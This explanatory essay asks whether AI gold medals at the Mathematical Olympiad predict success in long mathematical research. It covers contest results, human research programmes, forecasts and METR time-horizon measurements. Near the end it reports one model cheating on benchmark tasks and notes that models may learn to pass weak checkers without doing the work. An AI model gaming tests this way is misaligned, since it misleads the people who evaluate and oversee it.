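# From Olympiad problems to multi-year research: does AI success in mathematics extend to long work?

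## What an Olympiad sitting asks for, and what a research programme asks for

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest where school students write proofs for six hard problems over two days. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's problems. Many mathematicians replied that their own work is little like an exam, because a research problem can take years and often nobody knows at the start whether it has a solution. People still disagree about how well success on Olympiad problems predicts success in long research, and the 2026 AI proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis have made the question more pressing.

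An Olympiad *sitting* is one uninterrupted exam session. A *research programme* is months or years of connected work towards a goal. It develops definitions, methods and *lemmas*, which are intermediate results used to prove larger ones, and it raises new questions along the way.

### The contest

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 and now draws teams of up to six students from over 110 countries. Contestants must be under 20 and may not yet have enrolled at a university. They receive three problems on each of two consecutive days and have four and a half hours each day to solve them. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. According to the IMO, only a few of the more than 600 contestants reach it in a typical year, and sometimes none do. About half the contestants win a medal, with roughly one gold for every two silvers and three bronzes.

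The Olympiad format excludes, by design, much of what makes research hard. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country submits its proposed problems with solutions, and the problems should cover pre-university mathematics. A contestant therefore knows that somebody has already written a solution to each problem and that it needs no theory from beyond school. Contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses but no books or calculators. A jury of team leaders chooses the six problems and approves the marking schemes before the contest starts. The jury plans the difficulty to rise in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so a problem's position gives contestants a hint about how hard it is.

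The problems are still hard. They are new, they come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and full marks require a complete and correct proof.

### The machine scores

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an announcement by Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, that an experimental large language model (a program that learns from text to predict what comes next) had solved five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points. The model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs and had to agree unanimously; the organisers took no part. Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's system had also solved five problems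 for 35 points. Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming that score (Dawn, 2025). Five human contestants scored all 42 points that year.

Dolinar qualified his confirmation by saying that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, the computing power they used or the absence of human help. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by one of the people who mark the scripts, describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for marks on the spot, without the marking schemes and consultation of the normal process. These complaints concern the comparison with human contestants more than the mathematics. OpenAI published its model's proofs, so anyone competent could check them.

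In July 2026, Huawei and the social-media company Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect score of 42, which seven of 666 human contestants also reached, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) reported 30 points for a system from Nvidia, one point above the gold cutoff. Xiaohongshu says it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading, and Nvidia's team says official graders marked its solutions, but all three scores rest on the companies' own statements.

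Nvidia's account gives an idea of how much work a sitting takes for a machine. For each problem, the system first wrote 384 separate attempts at a proof. Two specially trained versions of its language model then judged each attempt a total of 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks every time. Otherwise, the system revised the best attempts and judged them again, for up to eight rounds. It generated about 707 million *tokens*, the units in which a language model reads and writes text, each somewhat shorter than a word, to find the six proofs that the team submitted.

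All six proofs were ready within 100 minutes, and the rest of the sitting brought no improvement. The team let the search continue past the deadline, and after almost eight and a half hours it produced a better attempt at problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave this attempt four points, up from one for the original. The extra time did not improve the attempt at problem 3, the other hard problem. These two results are limited evidence about whether more time helps on hard problems.

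The Nvidia system used no tools. Much of the later AI work in mathematics relies on *agents*, which are AI models that work through many steps by themselves, using tools such as code, search and messages to other agents.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The best-known research programme by a single mathematician is probably Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand the statement, but the proof uses mathematics that seems unrelated to it. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that any counterexample to the theorem would produce an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) that an existing conjecture ruled out. Wiles therefore set out to prove enough of that conjecture to imply the theorem, instead of working on the original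 equation directly.

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in private, and announced a proof in June 1993. Checking then revealed a gap in a step the conclusion depended on. In September 1994 Wiles, working with his former student Richard Taylor, got around the gap by returning to a method he had abandoned. The proof appeared in 1995. In an exam, the 1993 proof would have received partial credit, and Wiles would have had no chance to repair it.

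### From a perfect score to a Fields Medal

Jacob Tsimerman has succeeded at both Olympiad problems and long research. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) follows him from a perfect score at the 2004 Olympiad to the 2026 Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize for mathematicians under 40. The article also traces one problem, the André–Oort conjecture, from his student years to a full proof, so readers can see what he had to learn in between.

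Tsimerman's early work was mostly reading. He took a degree at Toronto in two years and started graduate school at Princeton in 2006, where his adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him a long list of books and papers. He spent eight months on the list. The field seemed to grow as he read, and he eventually begged for a concrete problem. Sarnak gave him one in an area he had hoped to avoid. He solved it, and the solution became his first result.

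Sarnak then gave Tsimerman a series of hard problems. Tsimerman thought about each for a few months, reported that he had got nowhere, and received another. Sarnak, who did not expect solutions, wanted his student to find out where the difficulties lie and form an intuition about them, which in Sarnak's view comes much more from trying and failing than from instruction.

André–Oort was one of these problems. Yves André posed a limited form of it in 1989, and Frans Oort posed a more general one in 1995. The conjecture concerns geometric spaces in which each point stands for a mathematical object. Some points are "special", meaning that their objects have unusually rich arithmetic properties. Roughly, the conjecture is that if many special points lie in one region, there must be a geometric reason.

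By 2010, a group based in France had proved the conjecture by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which was itself unproved. Jonathan Pila, at Oxford, had a method that didn't need this assumption but worked only for the simplest case. Sarnak thought Pila's method might generalise, with "millions of hurdles along the way".

Tsimerman's contribution at this stage was in effect a lemma. The symmetries of the number system in which a special point is defined carry it to other special points, and together these points form its Galois orbit. Tsimerman set out to prove a lower bound on the size of these orbits. Pila's approach needed this bound because it compares two counts. Geometry limits how many special points a region can contain without a geometric reason, and the orbits guarantee a minimum number. If the minimum exceeds the limit, there must be a geometric reason. In his dissertation,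 Tsimerman combined the two bounds and proved an important special case.

The full proof, by Tsimerman, Pila and Ananth Shankar, came in 2021. Tsimerman had spent part of the decade applying tools from André–Oort to Hodge theory, a different area of geometry, where he, Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe proved a conjecture of Philip Griffiths from the 1970s and built a framework that later led to further results. So the 26 years between Oort's version and the proof are *calendar time*, the time a problem has stood open. The *working time*, the hours people put in, is smaller, and for most famous problems nobody recorded it.

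### A proof by nine people

Some research programmes are too large for one career. In a 1967 letter to André Weil, Robert Langlands proposed a web of connections between number theory and harmonic analysis, the study of how complicated functions break down into simple waves. Fermat's Last Theorem is tied to one special case. In the 1980s Vladimir Drinfeld developed a geometric version of the conjecture, which relates two kinds of data attached to a surface. The first kind uses matrices to describe how loops can run around the surface. The second consists of certain "sheaves", which are rules that assign a vector space to each point.

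Scientific American's *Breakthrough Proof Brings Mathematics Closer to a Grand Unified Theory* describes how the proof developed. In the 1990s Drinfeld and Alexander Beilinson explained how to build the right sheaves, in a paper of nearly 400 pages that has never been formally published. Dennis Gaitsgory and Dima Arinkin made the conjectured relationship more precise in 2012, and Gaitsgory then wrote a step-by-step outline of a possible proof. In 2024 a group of nine, led by Gaitsgory and Sam Raskin, wrote up the proof in five papers totalling almost 1,000 pages. As of July 2025 the papers were with journals, and mathematicians expected the review to take years.

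Much of this work went into finding the right statement to prove, and the result raised more questions than it answered. It covers only the "unramified" case, in which the surface behaves well around every point, and Gaitsgory was soon working on the rest. Peter Scholze, who found the subject incomprehensible until about 2014, said of the proof that he was "mining it for parts".

### What the longer task adds

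In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl contrasts the time involved. An Olympiad takes nine hours, while a problem at the frontier might take nine years. But more time alone would not turn an Olympiad problem into research. Nobody could promise Tsimerman that André–Oort was true or that the tools to prove it existed yet, and nobody gave him the lemma about orbits as a problem to solve. He had to choose a route himself, and a wrong choice could waste months.

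Research also requires knowledge of the literature. Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Riehl found a similar gap in the chatbots of 2025, which tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the edge of her field. All the models she asked wrongly applied a fact about ordinary categories to infinite-dimensional ones.

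Research results also depend on one another, so a mistake in a lemma can invalidate every later result that uses it, as a gap found in 1993 nearly did to Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Olympiad problems are independent, so a contestant who makes a mistake on problem 2 loses at most seven points and can still solve problem 3.

Mathematicians disagree about whether competitions prepare people for the dead ends of research. Many think competitions teach the wrong habits, because every problem is guaranteed to have a solution. Tsimerman disagrees. He says competitions taught him to stay with a problem for hours while almost certainly stuck, and adds, "If that's not research math, I don't know what is." His own history partly supports him. His persistence carried over from the Olympiad, but he still needed years of reading and failed attempts before it produced a major theorem.

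Finally, research has no examiner with a marking scheme. In Nvidia's run, the system's internal judges put its total at about 32 points, as did a separate panel of AI models that graded the proofs afterwards, but the official graders gave it 30. Moshkov and colleagues report that both sets of AI judges gave too much credit to the same two faulty proofs, on problems 3 and 6. The official marks revealed this error, but a new theorem has no such marks, so specialists have to read the argument line by line.

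Software can take over part of that reading. *Lean* is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a small trusted program can check every step. *Formalisation* means writing a statement and its proof in such a language. A human reader then only has to check that the formal statement means what it should. At the 2025 Olympiad, the start-up Harmonic produced formal proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance solved four. However, somebody first had to put the questions into a form the models could handle, and the systems took days.

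## Three views on whether short success leads to long success

People argued about what an Olympiad gold medal would mean for research well before an AI system won one. Some expect AI systems to move from short tasks to long ones by getting better at one skill. Others think research needs abilities that an exam does not test, so a gold medal is weak evidence that a system has them. A third group thinks AI systems can reach results that take people years by working differently, drawing on more reading and making far more attempts.

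### Long work as the same skill, kept up for longer

When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's Olympiad result in July 2025, he compared four tests by estimating how long one problem takes a very good human. Each estimate is ten times the one before. A problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, takes about 0.1 minutes. One from MATH, a set of harder school competition problems, takes about 1 minute. A problem on the AIME, an American contest with 15 problems in three hours, takes about 10 minutes, and an Olympiad problem takes about 100.

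In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei said that two years earlier his field was still thinking about grade-school problems. He described the progress since then as a growing *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

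The forecast below extrapolates from the ladder and is not Wei's own. Three steps took about two years. At that pace, four more would bring AI systems to a million minutes of work in early 2028. A million minutes is roughly eight years of full-time work, a little more than Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem.

For this to work, the methods behind the gold medal have to carry over to other long tasks. Wei and his colleague Sheryl Hsu gave some reasons to expect that. They trained a general-purpose model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and penalises bad. Earlier reasoning models did best on problems where the correct answer is a single number, which are easy to mark. Proofs are harder to mark, and Hsu pointed out that most real tasks are too. The team also let the model work for hours before answering, and Hsu said the extra time brought surprising gains.

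The quality of the work must also hold up as it gets longer. Wei said some of the model's proofs ran five to ten pages without mistakes, at a time when many leading models could not write a coherent five-page report. On problem 6, the model gave no answer instead of a wrong one. Wei took this as an early sign that a model can recognise when it has no solution. That ability would matter a great deal in a research programme, because later results could rest on a false lemma.

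OpenAI's team did not claim that research was close. The summary of Sequoia Capital's interview with them, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, mentions a "humbling gap" between competition problems and research breakthroughs. The medal may also be weak evidence of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If so, the top step of Wei's ladder is a smaller advance than its length suggests.

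Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had already proposed a more general version of the ladder in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He argued against treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, as a single threshold. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-hour AGI would beat experts at exams and problem sets, a 1-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers, a 1-month AGI at making new scientific discoveries, and a 1-year AGI at basically everything.

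Ngo gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a project that takes people longer than a year. He thought people could almost always divide such projects into parts that do not require an overview of the whole. On this view, an AI system could prove a theorem like Wiles's without staying coherent for seven years. However, someone first has to work out how to divide the project, and Wiles could start dividing up his only after Ribet's 1986 result.

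Ngo agreed that longer tasks are harder. The longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can collect less data. These are reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't imply that long tasks need a separate ability.

His forecasts in 2023 were fairly cautious about research. He thought existing systems were a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He expected that by the end of 2025 AI would have proved at least one new theorem, but that the best humans would still be better at producing new theorems and at pursuing a plan over several days. In the comments on the post, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away.

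One participant in that discussion expected much faster progress. They thought a system that was really good at all tasks of about half an hour would need only a little more training to handle much longer ones. Developers could train it mostly on short tasks, then fine-tune it on a few long ones. The participant also expected such systems to speed up AI research, so that each further step would take less time than the last. This is the strongest version of the claim that short success leads to long success, because short tasks would provide most of the training for long ones.

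In another online discussion from around the same time, one participant rated the difficulty of high-school problems at 1, Olympiad problems at 100, typical research problems at 10,000 and the hardest research problems at 1,000,000. On a logarithmic scale, this puts the Olympiad halfway between high school and typical research. Another participant thought that 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, together with a serious effort to collect suitable data, could close the gap between Olympiad gold and research that transforms the economy. The first participant was doubtful about the data, because people have written down plenty of easy problems with solutions but much less of the work that goes into hard ones.

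### Long work as a different kind of work

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote in response to the gold medals that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each Olympiad problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. He thought AI systems faced many of the same obstacles in research as in other jobs: "Long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards, lack of training data, etc." (quoted in Willison, 21 July 2025).

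The history of the André–Oort conjecture illustrates these obstacles in mathematics. *Long context* is the need to keep a large body of material in use, such as the books and papers that Tsimerman spent eight months reading. *Long-term planning* includes deciding that a bound on Galois orbits is worth proving because another mathematician's method needs it. *Consistency* means that definitions and lemmas still fit together after years of changes. The rewards are unclear because nobody can grade a failed three-month attempt, which may still have been useful. Training data is scarce because published papers mostly contain only the finished argument.

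Litt allowed that researchers might soon overcome some or all of these obstacles, or might have done so already. But he said that, on the evidence of the medal at the time, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon.

Other sceptics focused on the skills that contests reward. Kevin Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with a gold medal and no way to help the researchers there. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who placed sixth in the USA Math Olympiad as a school student, wrote that many top mathematicians did well in contests but many others did not, and that many top contestants became competent but not outstanding mathematicians. They concluded that Olympiad skills are sometimes useful in research but are far from the most important ones.

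Marcus and Davis also questioned whether the companies' methods were as general as claimed, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025). Neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones, so outsiders had little reason to expect the same success on other problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which Marcus and Davis called "pure fantasy". By their count, an AI system had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996.

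In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, began presenting a more mechanical argument. A language model writes one token after another, and each token has a small chance of introducing an error. If the model can never recover from an error, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length. A ten-page proof would then be poor evidence that the same model could write a thousand-page one, even if its error rate per token stayed the same. LeCun concluded that more training would not fix the problem and that AI needed a different design. The argument depends on errors being permanent, but human mathematicians often repair theirs, as Wiles did a year after presenting his 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

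#### Learning while working

A human researcher also learns during a project, even from failures, which is why Sarnak gave Tsimerman problems he did not expect him to solve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main weakness of AI systems as workers is that they lack this ability, known as *continual learning*.

Patel (2025) based this view on more than a hundred hours of trying to use language models to produce his podcast. The models were passable at short tasks such as tidying transcripts, but they did not improve with practice as an employee would. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions got better after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but it lost everything it had learned about his preferences when the session ended.

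Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has to play from the notes alone. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. He expected written summaries of earlier sessions to have the same weakness. In June 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human, for any white-collar work.

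AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to explain why notes would not be enough. Training sets a language model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In normal use the weights then stay fixed, and only the input text changes. In a thought experiment Byrnes proposes, developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into its input and ask it to answer hard questions that the books do not cover and to develop the subject further.

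Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. The concepts in linear algebra build on each other, so a reader cannot understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many new ideas it can build on each other in one pass. It can write notes to itself, but on the next pass it would understand them no better than the textbook. A human student would also find the first page unintelligible, but after some weeks she would understand it because studying had changed her brain.

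If Byrnes is right, language models can make a lot of progress in mathematics by using concepts from their training data, but they cannot build a new field by themselves. He concludes that a group of such models, sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years with no human help, would not invent new sciences.

A serious reply is that a model can write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text, so that a later pass can take up the new idea quickly. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write such explanations and to notice when one has not worked. The person who made this reply agreed that current models were bad at this, but thought that much of AI research might require little of this ability because the field's existing concepts were already well developed. That may also be true of many open problems in mathematics, but in a research programme like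 the geometric Langlands proof, finding the right concepts took decades.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the difference is one of degree. He thought people learn at work mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can imitate. AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience. Both abilities were improving, so he saw no fundamental barrier.

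### Reaching the result by another route

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts much of the case about learning. In an interview with Patel on 20 March 2026, he said a model forgets what it has just done when a new session starts. He also thought models were poor at building on partial progress. When two mathematicians work together, they test an idea, see how it fails, modify it and gradually map out what works. Tao saw much more trial and error in AI systems.

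Even so, he expected them to produce important mathematics, because they "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth". He compared them to machines that can jump two metres into the air, released in the dark among cliffs of unknown height. They cannot grab a handhold halfway up a tall cliff and continue from there, but they can try every wall in the range, and some of the unclimbed walls are low.

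When mathematicians take up a new problem, Terence Tao said, they usually start by trying the standard methods that worked on similar ones. This approach relies partly on breadth of reading. In a typical paper in a top journal, existing methods handle about 80% of the problem and the authors have to invent something for the rest. AI systems were becoming very good at applying existing methods, but Tao had not yet seen them invent the missing part. In his experience, their suggestions for it wasted more time than they saved.

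A language model's wide reading could still shorten some long projects considerably. In the older discussion of Olympiad and research problems, one participant claimed that research problems in some areas are often easier than the harder Olympiad problems, because somebody who knows many earlier results can get far by combining them in fairly straightforward ways. Few people can do this, since learning the results takes so long. On this account, many of the years a person spends on a problem go into preparation a language model has already had in training.

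Another participant played down the advantage that contestants get from knowing each statement is true. A researcher has to either prove or disprove a statement, which may discourage a person, but a machine can attempt both at once. The participant estimated that not knowing whether a statement is true makes the task only about twice as hard, but acknowledged that research includes many other kinds of problems. One is choosing what to prove, as Tsimerman had to.

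The second advantage is parallel work. Patel told Tao that nobody can make a million copies of him and give each one a hundred years to work on a different problem, but AI systems that reach a given level can attempt every problem at that level. Patel therefore thought that AI with only human ability would be more powerful than any human mathematician. Tao agreed that AI has this breadth and said that mathematicians should redesign their work to use it, with large collections of problems for AI and a few deep ones for people.

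Making many attempts is useful only if someone can find the good ones quickly. Lean helps with this for proofs, and Tao said that having a formal language had made proofs much easier to automate. There is no comparable tool for judging whether a strategy is promising or a conjecture plausible, so mathematicians still depend on experts and time.

Tao also warned that large numbers of attempts make AI look more capable than it is. In systematic studies of the Erdős problems, a collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős, he estimated an AI tool's success rate on each problem at perhaps 1% or 2%. At 1%, a tool that tried 1,000 problems would solve about ten. People who saw only those ten solutions would get a very different impression of the tool from someone who had tried it on one problem of their own.

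This breadth does not help much with one particular hard problem if every attempt lacks the same idea. If each attempt instead had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would solve the problem about 95% of the time. But Tao's figure describes success across many problems, some of which may be far out of reach. He knew of three efforts to run leading models on every Erdős problem at once, and as of March 2026 they had produced no further solutions by AI alone.

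Tao expected AI to solve some of the most prestigious open problems, perhaps through a "backdoor" that everyone else had missed, while people who tried the same tools on their own problems would mostly fail. He thought the Riemann hypothesis would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. He could imagine smart people solving such a problem with extremely powerful AI tools, but he did not think fully autonomous attempts in one go were the right approach. He expected humans and AI working together to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer".

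### Changes of mind

By early 2026, Litt was far more impressed. In February, the First Proof challenge gave entrants one week to solve ten research-level questions with AI models, and the models solved more than half, with varying levels of autonomy. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Litt's response: "It’s very likely that this technology is bigger than the computer." The remark is about AI's importance and doesn't show which of his five obstacles he thought AI had overcome.

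Patel has changed his mind about what Olympiad success shows and about whether AI can make mathematical discoveries. In 2023 he asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won Olympiad gold would not simply be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. Three years later, in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel said Sanderson had been right. Patel had also long asked why models with so much knowledge never connected two ideas to make a discovery. After an AI system found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, he accepted that AI could do this in mathematics. He admitted that he was "totally moving the goalpost" by now wanting to see AI come up with interesting problems or new concepts.

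Sanderson, who had been interviewing mathematicians about AI for more than a year, noticed that their tone had changed somewhat between mid-2025 and 2026. In 2026, however, Byrnes was still defending his argument about learning. Tao and Sanderson both spoke of the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved in their 2026 interviews.

### Where the views part

Wei's and Ngo's arguments depend on human time being a reasonable measure of difficulty for AI. A commenter on Ngo's post challenged this by comparing two tasks that might each take a person a month. The commenter thought that summarising an extremely long book could soon be easy for a language model, while designing an unfamiliar kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might never be. The commenter had once done such design work and had spent a month or two building up concepts that existed nowhere on the internet. Ngo answered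 that one-month tasks would not all become possible at once, but would become possible closer together than people might otherwise expect. He also thought that an expert's summary after a month's work would draw on new concepts too, so AI would take longer to match it.

LeCun's argument implies that errors make long work unreliable even for a system that is excellent at short work, whereas Wei saw the ten-page proofs as evidence that a model can sustain careful reasoning. Both could be right, since a model might stay accurate for ten pages and still fail at a thousand. The important measurement is therefore how its error rate changes as the work gets longer.

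That rate would matter less if a person or program reliably rejected faulty steps, because a model could then make many mistakes and still finish with a correct proof. The case for breadth depends on reliable checking, since most attempts will be wrong. Greenblatt's concern about self-assessment applies here, because a model that trains or searches against a weak checker may learn to pass its checks without doing the work. Lean checks the steps of a proof much more reliably, but it doesn't assess whether a lemma is worth proving.

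The last disagreement is about what counts as success. Tao told Patel that in mathematics the process often matters more than the problem, which is mainly a way to measure progress. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he said that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about the field's goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

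Sanderson described two ways an AI system might prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says roughly that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. First, it might find a connection between two existing fields. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery once derived a formula for how these zeros are spaced, and when he met the physicist Freeman Dyson, Dyson recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A model with expert knowledge of both fields should be able to notice such a match without a meeting. Second, a proof might require a new "mountain" of theory, as Fermat's Last Theorem required two, one about elliptic curves and one about modular forms. Sanderson thought an AI that could build such a mountain would have a different kind of intelligence from the systems of 2026, and would probably have effects well beyond mathematics.

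Even people find this kind of theory hard to recognise at first. In the early nineteenth century, Niels Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois studied the same question and began to develop group theory, the general study of symmetry. Reviewers rejected his papers, and by Sanderson's account the idea took about a hundred years to reach a form that mathematicians agreed was good.

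## Does the time a human needs measure how hard a task is for AI?

Alexander Wei's ladder and Richard Ngo's t-AGI both rank tasks by how long a person needs for them. If each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by about the same amount, forecasters can extend the trend from an Olympiad problem to a seven-year project and predict when AI will be able to complete such a project. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from software tasks. Since 2025, METR, a research nonprofit, has measured the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

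### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits Ngo with the idea of measuring tasks by the time humans need. Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

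The team first timed professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives very slow attempts less weight. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the team fitted a curve to each agent's results:

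ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are fitted to the results. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on these tasks, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

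A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore predicts an agent's average over many tasks of one length much better than its result on any particular task.

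### The series up to 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) tested recent models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, about two hours for OpenAI's o3, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

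The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. With the larger task set, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of this difference comes from the new tasks, which made the trend steeper by lowering the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

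During 2026, METR began to run out of tasks that were long enough. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more have a measured human time. The other 26 have only estimates, and METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A few tasks can also change the result a lot. Removing the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7.

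When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

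Longer tasks would take a lot of labor to produce. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, an online post about the shortage, wrote that collecting the existing human times had already taken several researcher-years. The commenter added that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. As a result, the METR series has no reliable measurement for tasks that take a working week, and no measurement at all for tasks that take a working year.

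### Horizons for mathematics

METR's 2025 comparison across domains covered nine existing benchmarks, including two of contest mathematics, MATH and Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME). On contest mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons doubled every two to six months (about three months on Mock AIME). Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at its screen.

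The human times for mathematics are rough. For MATH, Thomas Kwa of METR attempted 28 questions himself and got 24 right. For Mock AIME, he estimated how a contestant should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. He then divided each time by the chance that a strong contestant gets the question right, which falls from 98% on question 1 to 10% on question 15. This raises the last question's time from about 24 minutes to about four hours, which is longer than the exam. The longest estimates therefore depend heavily on a guess about how often people fail.

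Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used recorded solving times instead. Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by combining an insight with some programming. Each answer is a single number, and the site records how soon after publication users submit it. Holmes and Schmitt took 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026 and averaged the five fastest times for each.

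On these problems, the horizon was 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4, 3.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best horizon had doubled about every 75 days since March 2025. However, only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than these horizons, and the 90% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. The human times also come from the fastest solvers in a large online community. The models would probably have longer horizons if they were measured against a broader group of strong solvers.

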